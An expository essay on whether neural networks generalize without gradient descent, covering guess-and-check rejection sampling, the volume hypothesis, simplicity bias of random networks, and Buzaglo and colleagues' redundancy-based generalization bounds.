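# Guess and check: do neural networks generalize without gradient descent?

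## What guess and check is and what it tests

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. The architecture (the number of layers, the number of units in each, and how they connect) fixes the form of the function, and the weights determine which function of that form the network computes. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights. It then repeatedly measures the error on a small batch of labeled examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, until the network gets the training examples right.

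Guess and check draws all of a network's weights at random, instead of adjusting them gradually, and tests whether the network classifies every training example correctly. If it doesn't, the procedure discards all the weights and draws again. This is impractical for building useful networks because the number of draws grows roughly exponentially with the number of training examples, and the main experiments use at most 32. Networks trained by gradient descent usually generalize, meaning that they do well on examples outside their training set, but researchers disagree about how much of that success is due to gradient descent. Guess and check serves as a control because it removes gradient descent and keeps the architecture and the data.

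### Why fitting the data is not enough

Classical statistical learning theory gives generalization guarantees for learners that can express only a limited set of functions. Modern networks can express so many functions that these guarantees become vacuous. The standard demonstration is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Without the usual aids to generalization, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what random guessing gets with ten classes.

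Networks that fit the true training labels, rather than random ones, can also generalize badly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by searching for bad networks on purpose. They kept the true training labels but added a term to the loss (the number that training lowers) that rewarded wrong answers on a further set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy and training with the added term gave 28.2%, though both networks classified the training set perfectly. On a two-class toy problem, the same group also found bad networks near the path that SGD takes. Close to every point they checked, there was a network that fit the training data but had under 53% test accuracy, while SGD itself ended at 98.5%.

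So a training set doesn't determine a single network. Many networks fit it perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the learning algorithm needs some way of breaking ties among them. What breaks the tie, and why does it so often favor networks that generalize?

### Two candidate sources

The usual answer is *optimizer bias*, a preference among fitting networks that comes from the training algorithm. In simple cases, one can prove that it exists. When a linear model has more features than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data, and Zhang and colleagues show that SGD converges to one with small weights.

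The rival answer is *architectural bias*, a preference already present when the weights are random. Perhaps most weight settings that fit the training data generalize well, so almost any method of finding one would work. Huang and colleagues leaned toward this explanation after training one image network with thirteen different optimization methods, all of which generalized far better than a linear model that also fit the training data. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because all thirteen methods improve the network step by step and could share a bias that comes from doing so.

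Guess and check doesn't use gradient steps, so comparing it with SGD can help separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the architecture. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) enlarge a network and train it with both methods. They attribute a change in test accuracy to the architecture if both methods show it, and to the optimizer if only SGD does.

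### The algorithm

The procedure needs an architecture, a training set, and a *weight prior*, which is a probability distribution over weights chosen before anyone looks at the training data. In Chiang, Ni and colleagues' slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, each weight is a random number between −1 and 1. Then:

1. Draw a complete set of weights from the weight prior.
2. Run the resulting network on every training example.
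3. If it classifies all of them correctly, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise discard the weights and go back to step 1.

A failed draw does not influence the next one, however close it came. Some versions replace the test in step 3 with a threshold and accept any network whose training loss falls below it.

It is easy to work out what distribution the returned network follows. Let *p* be the chance that a single draw fits the training data, and let *h* be some function that fits, with probability *P*(*h*) of turning up on any one draw. For guess and check to return *h* on draw number *t*, the first *t* − 1 draws must fail and the next must give *h*, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*t*−1) × *P*(*h*). Adding this up over all *t* gives

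*P*(*h*) / *p*.

Guess and check takes the original distribution over functions, removes every function that does not fit the training data, and rescales the rest so that the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call the result the *posterior*, here for a likelihood of one if the network fits and zero if it does not. One run of guess and check is therefore one draw from the posterior by rejection sampling, an equivalence that Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use throughout *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*.

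This equivalence lets the procedure be used for measurement. Separate runs are independent samples, so the average test accuracy of many random fitting networks estimates the expected accuracy of a random fitting network, which Peleg and Hein compare with SGD. The procedure also gives an estimate of *p*, which is *N*/*M* if it takes *M* draws to collect *N* fitting networks.

A run needs 1/*p* draws on average. If a network labeled *n* two-class examples by flipping coins, *p* would be 1/2ⁿ, so 16 examples would take 65,536 draws on average and 32 would take about 4.3 billion. Real random networks deviate from this baseline, and Peleg and Hein warn that *p* can fall below it, because a random network may tend to give every input the same label, which makes it less likely to fit a training set that contains both labels.

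### How a flat weight prior becomes an uneven function prior

It seems odd at first that random weights could favor anything if every weight setting is equally likely.

Different weight settings can compute the same function, so the probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. A function computed by many settings therefore turns up more often than one computed by few. The resulting distribution over functions is the *function prior*, and it can be very lopsided even when the weight prior is flat.

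Buzaglo and colleagues give a toy example without a network. Functions are described by strings of exactly 100 bits (the length is illustrative), and a reader stops at the first end marker and ignores the rest. Each string is equally likely to be drawn. A function whose description takes 20 bits, marker included, comes up whenever the first 20 bits are right, since the other 80 can be anything. Its probability is at least 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A function whose only description uses all 100 bits has probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. This preference for short descriptions comes from the unused bits, and it disappears if one draws uniformly from the valid descriptions alone, with no padding.

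Networks also have unused parts. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Buzaglo and colleagues rely on this kind of redundancy in their proofs about randomly sampled networks that fit the training data.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the effect in a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted. It takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. Under a flat function prior, each would have a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹, and a sample of ten billion would almost certainly contain no repeats. In samples of up to ten billion random weight settings, however, some functions appeared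 repeatedly, and the frequent ones were simple by several measures of complexity. The frequencies followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89 and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion samples can directly reveal only about ten orders of magnitude, but the observed part is already far from flat.

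This *simplicity bias* helps only if the true labels follow a fairly simple rule. When Valle Pérez and colleagues gave their network complex, random-looking target functions, it generalized badly.

### Volume, in total and by basin

The *volume* of a set of weight settings is its probability under the weight prior, so the algorithm's *p* is the total volume of all fitting networks. Ordinary geometric volume would be a poor choice because the region of fitting weights can extend to infinity. Many networks use units that pass positive signals through and set negative ones to zero, and multiplying all the weights in one layer of such a network by any positive number does not change its classifications. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found infinite volumes in real networks and recommend measuring volume with the distribution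 that sets the starting weights, which keeps every volume finite.

The *volume hypothesis* is the claim that, among fitting networks, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that do not. Researchers do not always distinguish between two measures of this volume. One is the total volume of all fitting networks with, say, at least 90% test accuracy, wherever they lie. The other is the volume of a single *basin*, a connected region of weight settings with low training loss. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define the hypothesis by total volume and note that other recent work defines it by the volume of a basin.

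Basins are attractive to study because small differences in their width make large differences in their volume, which grows as the *n*th power of width in a network with *n* weights. In a network with 10,000 weights, a basin that is 1% wider than another in every direction has about 10⁴³ times the volume. Huang and colleagues used this to argue that a random search would almost never land in a narrow bad basin. They start from a trained network, move away from it in thousands of random directions, and record how far they can go before the loss passes a cutoff.

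The number of basins also matters, not only their size. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a class of networks can make up most of the total even if each of its basins is small, provided it has enough of them. They also note that the measurement underestimates a basin's size because it counts only what lies in a straight line from the starting network, and that in high dimensions a single direction in which the basin extends unusually far can dominate the average.

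Guess and check draws networks from the whole weight prior and counts every network that fits equally, whether its basin is huge or tiny. It therefore measures the total share of the prior that fits, not the size of any one basin. Measuring around a trained network works at sizes that guess and check could never reach. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

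### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Take 16 training examples from two classes, so that coin-flip labels would fit once in 65,536 draws. Suppose that the fitting draws compute only two functions. One has 95% test accuracy and accounts for 70% of the fitting draws; the other has 60% test accuracy and accounts for the remaining 30%. Guess and check then averages

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%.

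Chance is 50%, so random networks that fit the training data do very well here, and the better function has more than twice the volume of the worse one. An optimizer might still return the better function every time and score 95%. The extra 10.5 points would be due to optimizer bias, but architectural bias would account for most of the improvement over chance.

If the better function occupies 1,000 equal basins and the worse one occupies a single basin, guess and check still averages 84.5%. But each good basin then holds 0.07% of the fitting volume and the bad basin holds 30%, so anyone comparing individual basins would conclude that volume favors bad generalization by a factor of more than 400.

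### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that neural networks do not need gradient descent to generalize may mean any of three things:

1. Random fitting networks beat chance.
2. Random fitting networks match networks trained by gradient descent.
3. Volume is the reason gradient descent generalizes.

The modest claim is that guess and check beats chance. If it does, the architecture and the data are enough for some generalization, and gradient descent cannot fully explain generalization. This would not show how much gradient descent adds. In the invented example, guess and check easily beats chance.

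The claim that guess and check matches gradient descent is stronger, and it fails in the example, where guess and check scores 10.5 points lower. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) states the volume hypothesis in roughly this form, that the generalization of large networks persists when guess and check replaces gradient descent. Experiments disagree about this claim. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, reported comparable test accuracy for the two methods on small training sets, but Peleg and Hein attribute the match to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD.

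Even a perfect match in average test accuracy would not show that volume is the reason the networks generalize. Suppose the optimizer in the example always returned some third function, so rare that guess and check never finds it, with 84.5% test accuracy. The averages would agree exactly, but volume would have nothing to do with it. Explaining a match by volume requires a further premise about how gradient descent selects among networks that fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version of the premise, that training draws from the posterior just as guess and check does, is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance of ending up in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume, regardless of what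 happens inside it.

Pakman and colleagues raise a different objection, which would hold even if gradient descent did sample networks by volume. Whether a network generalizes depends on the labels of examples it has not seen, so "the networks that generalize fill most of the volume" is a claim about the task as much as the architecture. They call it either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. They would start instead from simplicity bias, which can be defined without the test set, and treat the large volume of good networks as a consequence of it.

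## The case that volume is enough: the first experiments

Larger networks tend to generalize better than smaller ones. This is surprising because adding weights gives a network more ways to fit the training data and still fail on other data, so a method that chose at random among the networks that fit might do worse as the network grew. The usual explanation is that gradient-based optimizers avoid the networks that generalize badly. Chiang and colleagues tested this with guess and check, which cannot avoid those networks. Guess and check also generalized well, and they proposed the volume hypothesis to explain why.

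In their original statement of the hypothesis, which Scherlis and Belrose quote, they attribute the preference for good networks to some basins being larger than others. Guess and check measures total volume instead, so the experiments bear on a version of the hypothesis about total volume.

### Building a network that fits and fails

Chiang and colleagues tested whether their architecture could express networks that fit the training data but generalize badly. If it could not, every method of fitting the data would generalize, and comparing methods would be pointless. They trained networks with a "poisoned" loss, which rewards a network for fitting the training set and failing the test set. Their network, which had over 10,000 weights, could classify every training example correctly while misclassifying all 10,000 test examples.

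Huang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later experiments, had written such a loss as

(1 − *β*) × (average of −log *p* over the training set) + *β* × (average of −log(1 − *p*) over the poison set).

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives to an example's correct label. The left-hand average is small when the network is confidently right about the training examples, and the right-hand average is small when it is confidently wrong about the poison examples. The fraction of poison examples in each training batch is *β*, so setting *β* to zero gives ordinary training. In a large enough network, gradient descent can bring both averages close to zero.

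With two classes, a network that gets the whole test set wrong has in a sense learned the task, since swapping its two answers would give a perfect score. But it has to get the training examples right, so it must treat them as exceptions to the rule it follows everywhere else. This suggests why such networks might be rare among random draws, although it doesn't prove that they are.

Poisoned training can't show how rare bad networks are. It uses gradient descent and the labels of the examples the network is supposed to fail on, so it finds bad networks even if they occupy a tiny fraction of weight space. Guess and check favors neither good nor bad networks, so the mix it returns reflects their volumes.

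### The main experiment

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s that applies the same filters to every part of an image. They gave it two-class versions of the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples. Even with 32 examples, the network had more than 300 weights per example. They drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

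The draws are independent, so many machines can make them at once. Chiang and colleagues published code that trains large numbers of networks in parallel across machines and collects the results in a shared database.

They compared the random fitting networks with the same architecture trained by SGD, to see what gradient descent adds, and with a linear model, which can only separate the two classes with a flat boundary. The linear model helps rule out the possibility that the task is so easy that any model that fits the training data will also do well on test data. Huang and colleagues had used a linear model for a similar purpose on the full ten-class CIFAR-10. It had slightly more weights than their neural network and also fit the training set perfectly, but it reached only 49% test accuracy against the network's 92%.

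### Why the loss needs normalizing

All the networks in the comparison have 100% training accuracy, so training accuracy can't distinguish a network that barely fits from one that fits comfortably. Training loss isn't a reliable way to distinguish them either, because in LeNet it can change without changing the network's classifications.

With two classes, the usual loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−*m*)),

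where *m* is the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the other class. The network is right when *m* is positive. Suppose that *m* is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 multiplies *m* by 10 as well, and the loss falls to 0.313. Multiplying them by 100 brings it down to about 0.00005. All three networks classify every image identically.

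Chiang and colleagues noticed that this would let guess and check reach an arbitrarily low loss once it had a correct network, simply by scaling up the weights. They therefore normalized each layer before computing the loss, and did the same for networks trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein write the normalized margin as

*m* / (‖*W*₁‖ × ‖*W*₂‖ × … × ‖*W*_L‖),

where ‖*W*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer and *L* is the number of layers. Multiplying a layer by 100 now multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by 100, and the result stays the same. Putting this margin into the loss formula in place of *m* gives the normalized loss. A network that gets an example right always has a normalized loss below log 2, or about 0.693, on that example.

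A low normalized loss means that the network separates the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights. The product of the layer norms limits how fast the output can change as the image changes, so an image with a large normalized margin has to change by some minimum amount before its classification flips. Peleg and Hein point out that this limit is very loose, and that the looseness varies with the architecture. They accept the measure for comparing networks of the same architecture, but not networks of different architectures.

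### Comparing networks in the same loss bin

Chiang and colleagues then sorted the networks into bins by normalized loss and compared guess and check with SGD inside each bin, because the two methods usually end up at different losses. Most randomly guessed networks that fit the training data only just fit it, so their losses are relatively high. SGD keeps lowering the loss after it has fit the training data, and networks with lower losses generalize better.

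The average test accuracy of either method is the sum, over all bins, of

(share of its networks in the bin) × (their average test accuracy).

Two methods can therefore agree in every bin and still have very different averages. These invented numbers show how:

| | Test accuracy, high-loss bin | Test accuracy, low-loss bin | Share of networks in low-loss bin | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
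| Guess and check | 75% | 95% | 5% | 76% |
| SGD | 75% | 95% | 90% | 93% |

A table of results by bin would show a perfect match between the two methods, but a network trained by SGD would still score 17 points higher on average than one trained by the other method.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that without loss bins SGD would perform "much much better", because most of the solutions that guess and check finds have higher loss. How much this weakens their case depends on what one counts as the optimizer's contribution.

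In their defense, the normalized loss depends only on the weights and the training data, so requiring it to be low makes the check stricter without using gradients or test labels. Guess and check could keep drawing until it found a network in the low-loss bin. If accuracy within bins really is the same for both methods, that network would be as good on average as an SGD network from the same bin. The search would only take longer. If finding any fitting network takes 65,536 draws on average, as with 16 coin-flip labels, finding a low-loss one in the invented example would take about 1.3 million. On this view, SGD is a fast way to reach low-loss networks, and the architecture is responsible for how well they generalize.

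But those networks are then only a small part of the fitting volume. Ordinary guess and check accepts any network that fits, and most of the networks it accepts have a higher loss. If SGD reliably ends up in a small, better part of the fitting volume, that is optimizer bias. A match within bins therefore supports the claim that good networks outweigh bad ones at a given loss, but not the broader claim that random fitting networks generalize as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

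The experiment also provides little evidence about losses that only SGD reaches. Each comparison within a bin needs networks from both methods, and random draws rarely reach very low losses.

### What the random networks achieved

Chiang and colleagues found that, at the same normalized loss, guess and check performed very similarly to SGD on both the digits and the photographs. It also did much better than linear models on the digits.

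Peleg and Hein later reran the setup with the same range of weights. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks that fit them by each method. Test accuracy averaged 82.8% for guess and check and 83.6% for SGD. Chance is 50%, so guess and check achieved most of SGD's improvement over chance without using gradients.

The 82.8% average test accuracy also limits how much of the fitting volume can belong to bad networks. For this task, networks at or below chance (50%) can make up at most about 34% of it, and networks that get the whole test set wrong at most about 17%. These limits assume that all the other networks score 100%. Since they don't, the true shares are probably much smaller. Poisoned training shows that LeNet can fit the training images and still do terribly on the test set, but a random draw that fits these 16 images usually does much better.

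The rerun is harder to reconcile with the concession about loss bins. Its averages include all the networks, whatever their loss, and are almost equal, whereas Chiang and colleagues expected SGD to do far better without bins. The two groups may have trained SGD differently. Peleg and Hein attribute the similar averages to the starting weights, which leave SGD with very small gradients once it fits the data, so it makes little further progress.

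Another of Chiang and colleagues' findings doesn't depend on how well anyone trained networks with SGD. Among the random networks with 100% training accuracy, those with lower normalized loss had higher test accuracy. No optimizer had lowered their losses; they happened to separate the training examples more widely. So gradient descent doesn't create the link between low loss and good generalization, at least in this network and on these tasks. I think this is the best evidence in the experiments that the architecture contributes to generalization, even if SGD is what usually gets a network to a low loss.

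Chiang and colleagues also reported that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalized better as LeNet was made wider, by adding units to its layers. This bears on the puzzle about large networks. Widening a network adds more networks that fit the data but generalize poorly, so if guess and check still improves, the volume of good ones must be growing faster. The benefit of size would then come from the architecture. Peleg and Hein dispute the result, partly because it compares normalized losses across networks of different widths.

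### Larger tasks without gradients

Guess and check can't go much beyond these small tasks. A network that assigned labels uniformly at random from ten classes would get 100 training images right about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Real networks don't assign labels exactly this way, but Pakman and colleagues also judge it infeasible to extend the procedure to many classes or larger training sets.

For larger tasks, Chiang and colleagues turned to two other methods that work without gradients:

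- *Pattern Search* changes one weight at a time and keeps changes that lower the loss.
- *Random Greedy Search* tries random networks in the neighborhood of the best one found so far, and moves when it finds a better one.

They ran these searches on ten-class tasks with 100 to 1,000 training examples. They also tried few-shot tasks, which provide only a handful of labeled examples per class. For these they used ResNet-12, a deeper image network with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. The networks they found again generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. In the abstract of their conference paper, Chiang and colleagues conclude that the tendency to find networks that generalize is "generic", meaning that it doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

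Guess and check starts afresh with every draw, whereas these local searches build on their previous attempts. Where a local search ends up depends on where it starts and on which changes lower the loss along the way. This matters for the volume hypothesis because the search can favor a small region over a larger one that is harder to reach.

Suppose, for example, that a network has a single weight between 0 and 100. It fits the training data and generalizes well when the weight is between 30 and 39, and fits but generalizes badly when the weight is between 80 and 81. The good region has nine times the volume of the bad one, so guess and check returns a good network 90% of the time. Now suppose that the loss slopes down toward the good region from every starting point below 50, and toward the bad region from every starting point above 50. A local search that starts at random and takes small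 steps downhill returns a good network only 50% of the time, and so does gradient descent with small steps. The results of these two methods would match even though neither reflects the volumes of the regions.

This is why agreement between local search and SGD can't establish that volume explains generalization. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger experiments do "not directly support the volume hypothesis" and that they included them to be thorough.

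Many accounts of optimizer bias rely on particular features of SGD, such as the noise from measuring the error on small batches. Pattern Search doesn't calculate gradients, so noise in them can't explain its performance. But with small enough steps it still follows the slope of the loss, one weight at a time, because a very small change to a weight lowers the loss only if the loss slopes down in that direction. Any bias that comes from improving a network gradually could therefore affect Pattern Search as well as SGD.

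The direct evidence for the volume hypothesis in these experiments therefore comes from the two-class tasks with at most 32 training examples. Chiang and colleagues left the effect of more data for future work.

They also raised the possibility that volume sometimes favors networks with undesirable properties. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Chiang and colleagues compared two boundaries between classes and found that the less robust one had more than 10,000 times the volume of the other. They wondered whether architectures might favor fragile boundaries because those have more volume. If so, volume could explain both why a network does well on ordinary test images and why it is easy to fool.

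The experiments also don't explain why good networks take up more volume. Chiang and colleagues asked what bias larger networks have and why it helps, but did not offer an answer. Theorists have since tried to derive one for networks drawn uniformly from those that fit the data. One of the most recent attempts, *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), cites these experiments as a reason to doubt explanations that depend on a particular optimizer.

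## Why random fitting networks can generalize: the proofs

Chiang and colleagues found that random fitting networks often generalize well, but they left open why the good ones take up so much volume. Buzaglo and colleagues proposed an answer and proved it for several kinds of network. A simple function leaves many of a wide network's weights unused, so many weight settings compute it. If such a function fits the training data, guess and check tends to find it, or another function that fits, without trying too many networks. The fewer networks it tries, the smaller the chance that a bad one fits the training data by luck.

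### Redundancy

In the bit-string example, a function with a 20-bit description has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of coming up on each draw. Lengthening the strings from 100 bits to 1,000 allows many more complicated functions but doesn't change that chance. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that the effect depends on sampling. Sampling favors a short description only because so many strings begin with it. Each individual string is equally likely, so choosing the single most probable string would not favor one that begins with a short description.

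In a network, spare units correspond to the ignored bits. Suppose a small network, the *teacher*, produces the true labels, and a larger network, the *student*, has to fit them. The student is *quantized*, meaning that each of its parameters takes one of *Q* fixed values. These include zero, and the weight prior makes all *Q* equally likely. The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the outgoing weights of all its other units are zero.

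Suppose the teacher and student networks each have 20 inputs, one hidden layer and one output, with 3 hidden units in the teacher and 100 in the student. Besides its weights, each unit has an *offset*, a constant that it adds to its weighted inputs. The student has 2,201 parameters. To copy the teacher, 164 of them must take particular values: 63 for the three copied units and 101 for the output unit, which must give zero weight to the other 97 hidden units. The remaining 2,037 parameters can take any value. If each parameter has four possible values, a random student matches the teacher with probability at least 1 in 4¹⁶⁴, or about 1 in 10⁹⁹. A function that needed a particular value for all 2,201 parameters would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹³²⁵. Even multiplied by the 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings of the 100 hidden units, that probability would be far smaller than the student's probability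 of matching the teacher.

### Measurements of untrained networks

This count shows that a random student favors functions that a narrow network can compute. Several groups have measured whether random networks also favor functions that are simple in other ways.

Valle Pérez and colleagues, whose seven-input network produced some functions vastly more often than others, explain the pattern with a general result from algorithmic information theory. For many maps from random inputs to outputs, the probability of an output *f* is at most

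2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is roughly the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *f*. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling by a constant factor. But a ceiling on the probability of complex functions doesn't prove that simple ones are common, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes a bias only where one exists. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) closes this gap for the perceptron, a network with a single unit. It contains a proof that a random perceptron without an offset is much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones.

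For larger networks the evidence is experimental. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined the functions that many architectures compute when their weights are random. If a network has two inputs, its outputs over a grid of points form a grayscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by how well it compresses, and by the frequencies of the waves and the order of the polynomials that add up to it. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and set negative ones to zero, almost all gave simple pictures, regardless of their depth, their width or the size of their weights.

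Not every architecture has this simplicity bias. When Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLU with functions such as tanh or sine, complexity rose sharply with depth and with the size of the weights. Multiplying internal signals together also raised it, while shortcut connections around layers kept it low. As a control, they built a network whose functions, at random settings, contain all frequencies equally. Its pictures look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network too, but they found it practically useless because it has no preference for any level of complexity. This supports the architectural side of the debate, because gradient descent did not make up for the missing simplicity bias.

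In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened the simplicity bias of a ten-layer tanh network with seven yes-or-no inputs. They did this by drawing its weights from a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias generalized significantly worse on simple target functions, and both versions did badly on very complex ones.

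Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That still wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves the probability of a function, a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this at a standard deviation of 1. If each extra bit instead divides the probability by only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, then functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together 2^(0.2 × 90), or about 260,000, times as likely as functions with a complexity of 10 bits. A learner with this bias would mostly find complicated functions, even though each simple function is more likely than any complicated one.

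Mingard and colleagues trained their networks with a variant of SGD, and widening the curve also changes where SGD starts. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from training rather than the function prior. However, a calculation from the function prior and the data, without modeling SGD, predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks, which supports their reading.

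### From a likely teacher to a guarantee

Simplicity bias makes it plausible that random fitting networks generalize when the true labels follow a simple rule. Buzaglo and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the same function as the teacher. Such a network fits every possible training set, because the teacher produced the labels.

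1. Imagine drawing the whole sequence of networks before collecting the training data. This changes nothing, because the draws don't depend on the data. A copy of the teacher turns up after 1/*q* draws on average, and with probability at least 1 − δ/2 it turns up within the first *T* = log(2/δ)/*q* draws. Guess and check stops there at the latest, so it returns one of *T* networks that were fixed in advance.
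2. Call a network bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of new examples wrong. Any particular bad network classifies *N* independent training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which is less than e^(−ε*N*). The probability that at least one bad network among the *T* does so is at most *T* × e^(−ε*N*).
3. To keep this below δ/2, *N* must be at least log(2*T*/δ)/ε. Substituting *T* and rounding up slightly gives

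*N* > (−log *q* + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε.

The logarithms are natural. With this many training examples, guess and check has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a network with an error below ε. The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the student, so that number matters only if it changes *q*.

The guarantee covers a single random fitting network, which is stronger than a guarantee about the average. It also implies that, with 3 log(2/δ) replaced by 6 log(2/δ), bad networks occupy less than a fraction δ of the fitting volume for at least a fraction 1 − δ of training sets. This proves the volume hypothesis for tasks that have a teacher with a large enough *q*.

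Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier applied a related theorem that doesn't mention a teacher. It uses *p*, the probability that a random draw fits the training set. For large training sets, it says roughly that the average error of random fitting networks satisfies

−log(1 − error) ≤ (−log *p*) / *N*.

With coin-flip labels, the right-hand side would be log 2, and the bound would allow an error of 50%. So the theorem guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only if random networks fit the data much more often than coin flips would.

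### How likely the teacher is

The remaining step is to find out how small *q* can be. For a student of any depth, write *d*(*l*) for the number of units in layer *l* and *d*\*(*l*) for the number in the same layer of the teacher. Layer 0 is the input, which is the same size in both. Counting the parameters that must take particular values, as in the example with 164, gives

−log *q* ≤ log *Q* × the sum over layers of [*d*\*(*l*) × *d*(*l* − 1) + *d*\*(*l*)].

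The bound gets worse as the student gets wider, because it multiplies the teacher's width by the student's. Each copied unit has to ignore the spare units in the layer below, so it needs a particular weight from every student unit in that layer.

Buzaglo and colleagues get around this with *scaled neurons*. Each unit has an extra parameter, its scale, which multiplies its weighted inputs. Setting a spare unit's scale and offset to zero silences it, and every weight into or out of it is then free. The bound becomes

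−log *q* ≤ log *Q* × the sum over layers of [*d*\*(*l*) × *d*\*(*l* − 1) + 2*d*(*l*)].

In the scaled bound, each student unit adds two parameters to the count. For a middle layer with 10 teacher units and 100 student units, the count is 10 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 300 parameters, compared with 10 × 100 + 10 = 1,010 in the plain bound.

For the earlier example, with 20 inputs, 3 teacher units, 100 student units and one output, the scaled bound counts

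(3 × 20 + 2 × 100) + (1 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 265

parameters. With four possible values for each, −log *q* is at most 265 × log 4, or 367.4. To get an error below 10% with 95% confidence, set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

*N* > (367.4 + 3 log 40) / 0.1 ≈ 3,800.

A classical argument would instead count all the functions that the student might compute. The student has 2,302 parameters once each unit has a scale, and the requirement would be

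*N* ≥ (2,302 × log 4 + log 20) / 0.1 ≈ 32,000.

Redundancy therefore cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about eight. The scales don't help here, since the plain bound, with its 164 parameters, requires only about 2,400 examples. Scaled neurons can require fewer examples than the plain bound only in networks with more than one hidden layer.

More data makes the guarantee much stronger. With 10,000 examples, networks with an error above 10% would make up less than one part in 10⁴⁵ of the fitting volume, for all but a similarly tiny share of training sets.

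Nobody could run the procedure, though. The expected number of draws may be as large as 4²⁶⁵, or about 10¹⁶⁰. The true number should be smaller, since guess and check stops at the first network that fits, whether or not it copies the teacher. The count also leaves out some ways of copying the teacher, whose three units can sit in any three of the student's 100 places, in any order. If the three units differ, counting these arrangements makes a copy almost a million times as likely. That would still allow more than 10¹⁵³ draws, and it would lower the number of examples needed by only about 140, because that number depends on the logarithm of *q*. For comparison, if networks labeled 3,800 examples by coin flips, finding one that fit would take more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ draws, so redundancy shortens the search enormously.

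The experiments that people can run are too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply. With 32 training examples and ε = 0.1, ε*N* is 3.2, but the confidence term alone, 3 log 40, requires it to be at least 11.1. So however likely the teacher is, the bound can't guarantee 90% accuracy with 95% confidence on the tasks that Chiang and colleagues used. The proof describes a mechanism that may explain their results, but it doesn't predict them.

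### Whether a narrow teacher exists

If the teacher, the narrowest network that produces the true labels, is nearly as wide as the student, the student has few spare units and the guarantee is little better than the classical one. A narrow teacher, however, restricts what the labels can depend on. In the worked case, the teacher has 3 hidden units and 20 inputs, so the input can change in at least 17 independent directions without affecting the label. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that many real datasets effectively vary in few directions. They add that the restriction matters less for convolutional networks such as LeNet, because a color image gives them only three input channels.

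They also worked backwards from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, to find how small a teacher would have to be. They used the size of the training set and the real test errors of two well-known networks, and limited each weight to four values, which lowers these networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

| Student | Error to guarantee | Teacher's width relative to the student | Teacher's parameters |
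|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30% | 12.5% | about 241,000 |
| ResNet50 | 25% | 5% | about 159,000 |

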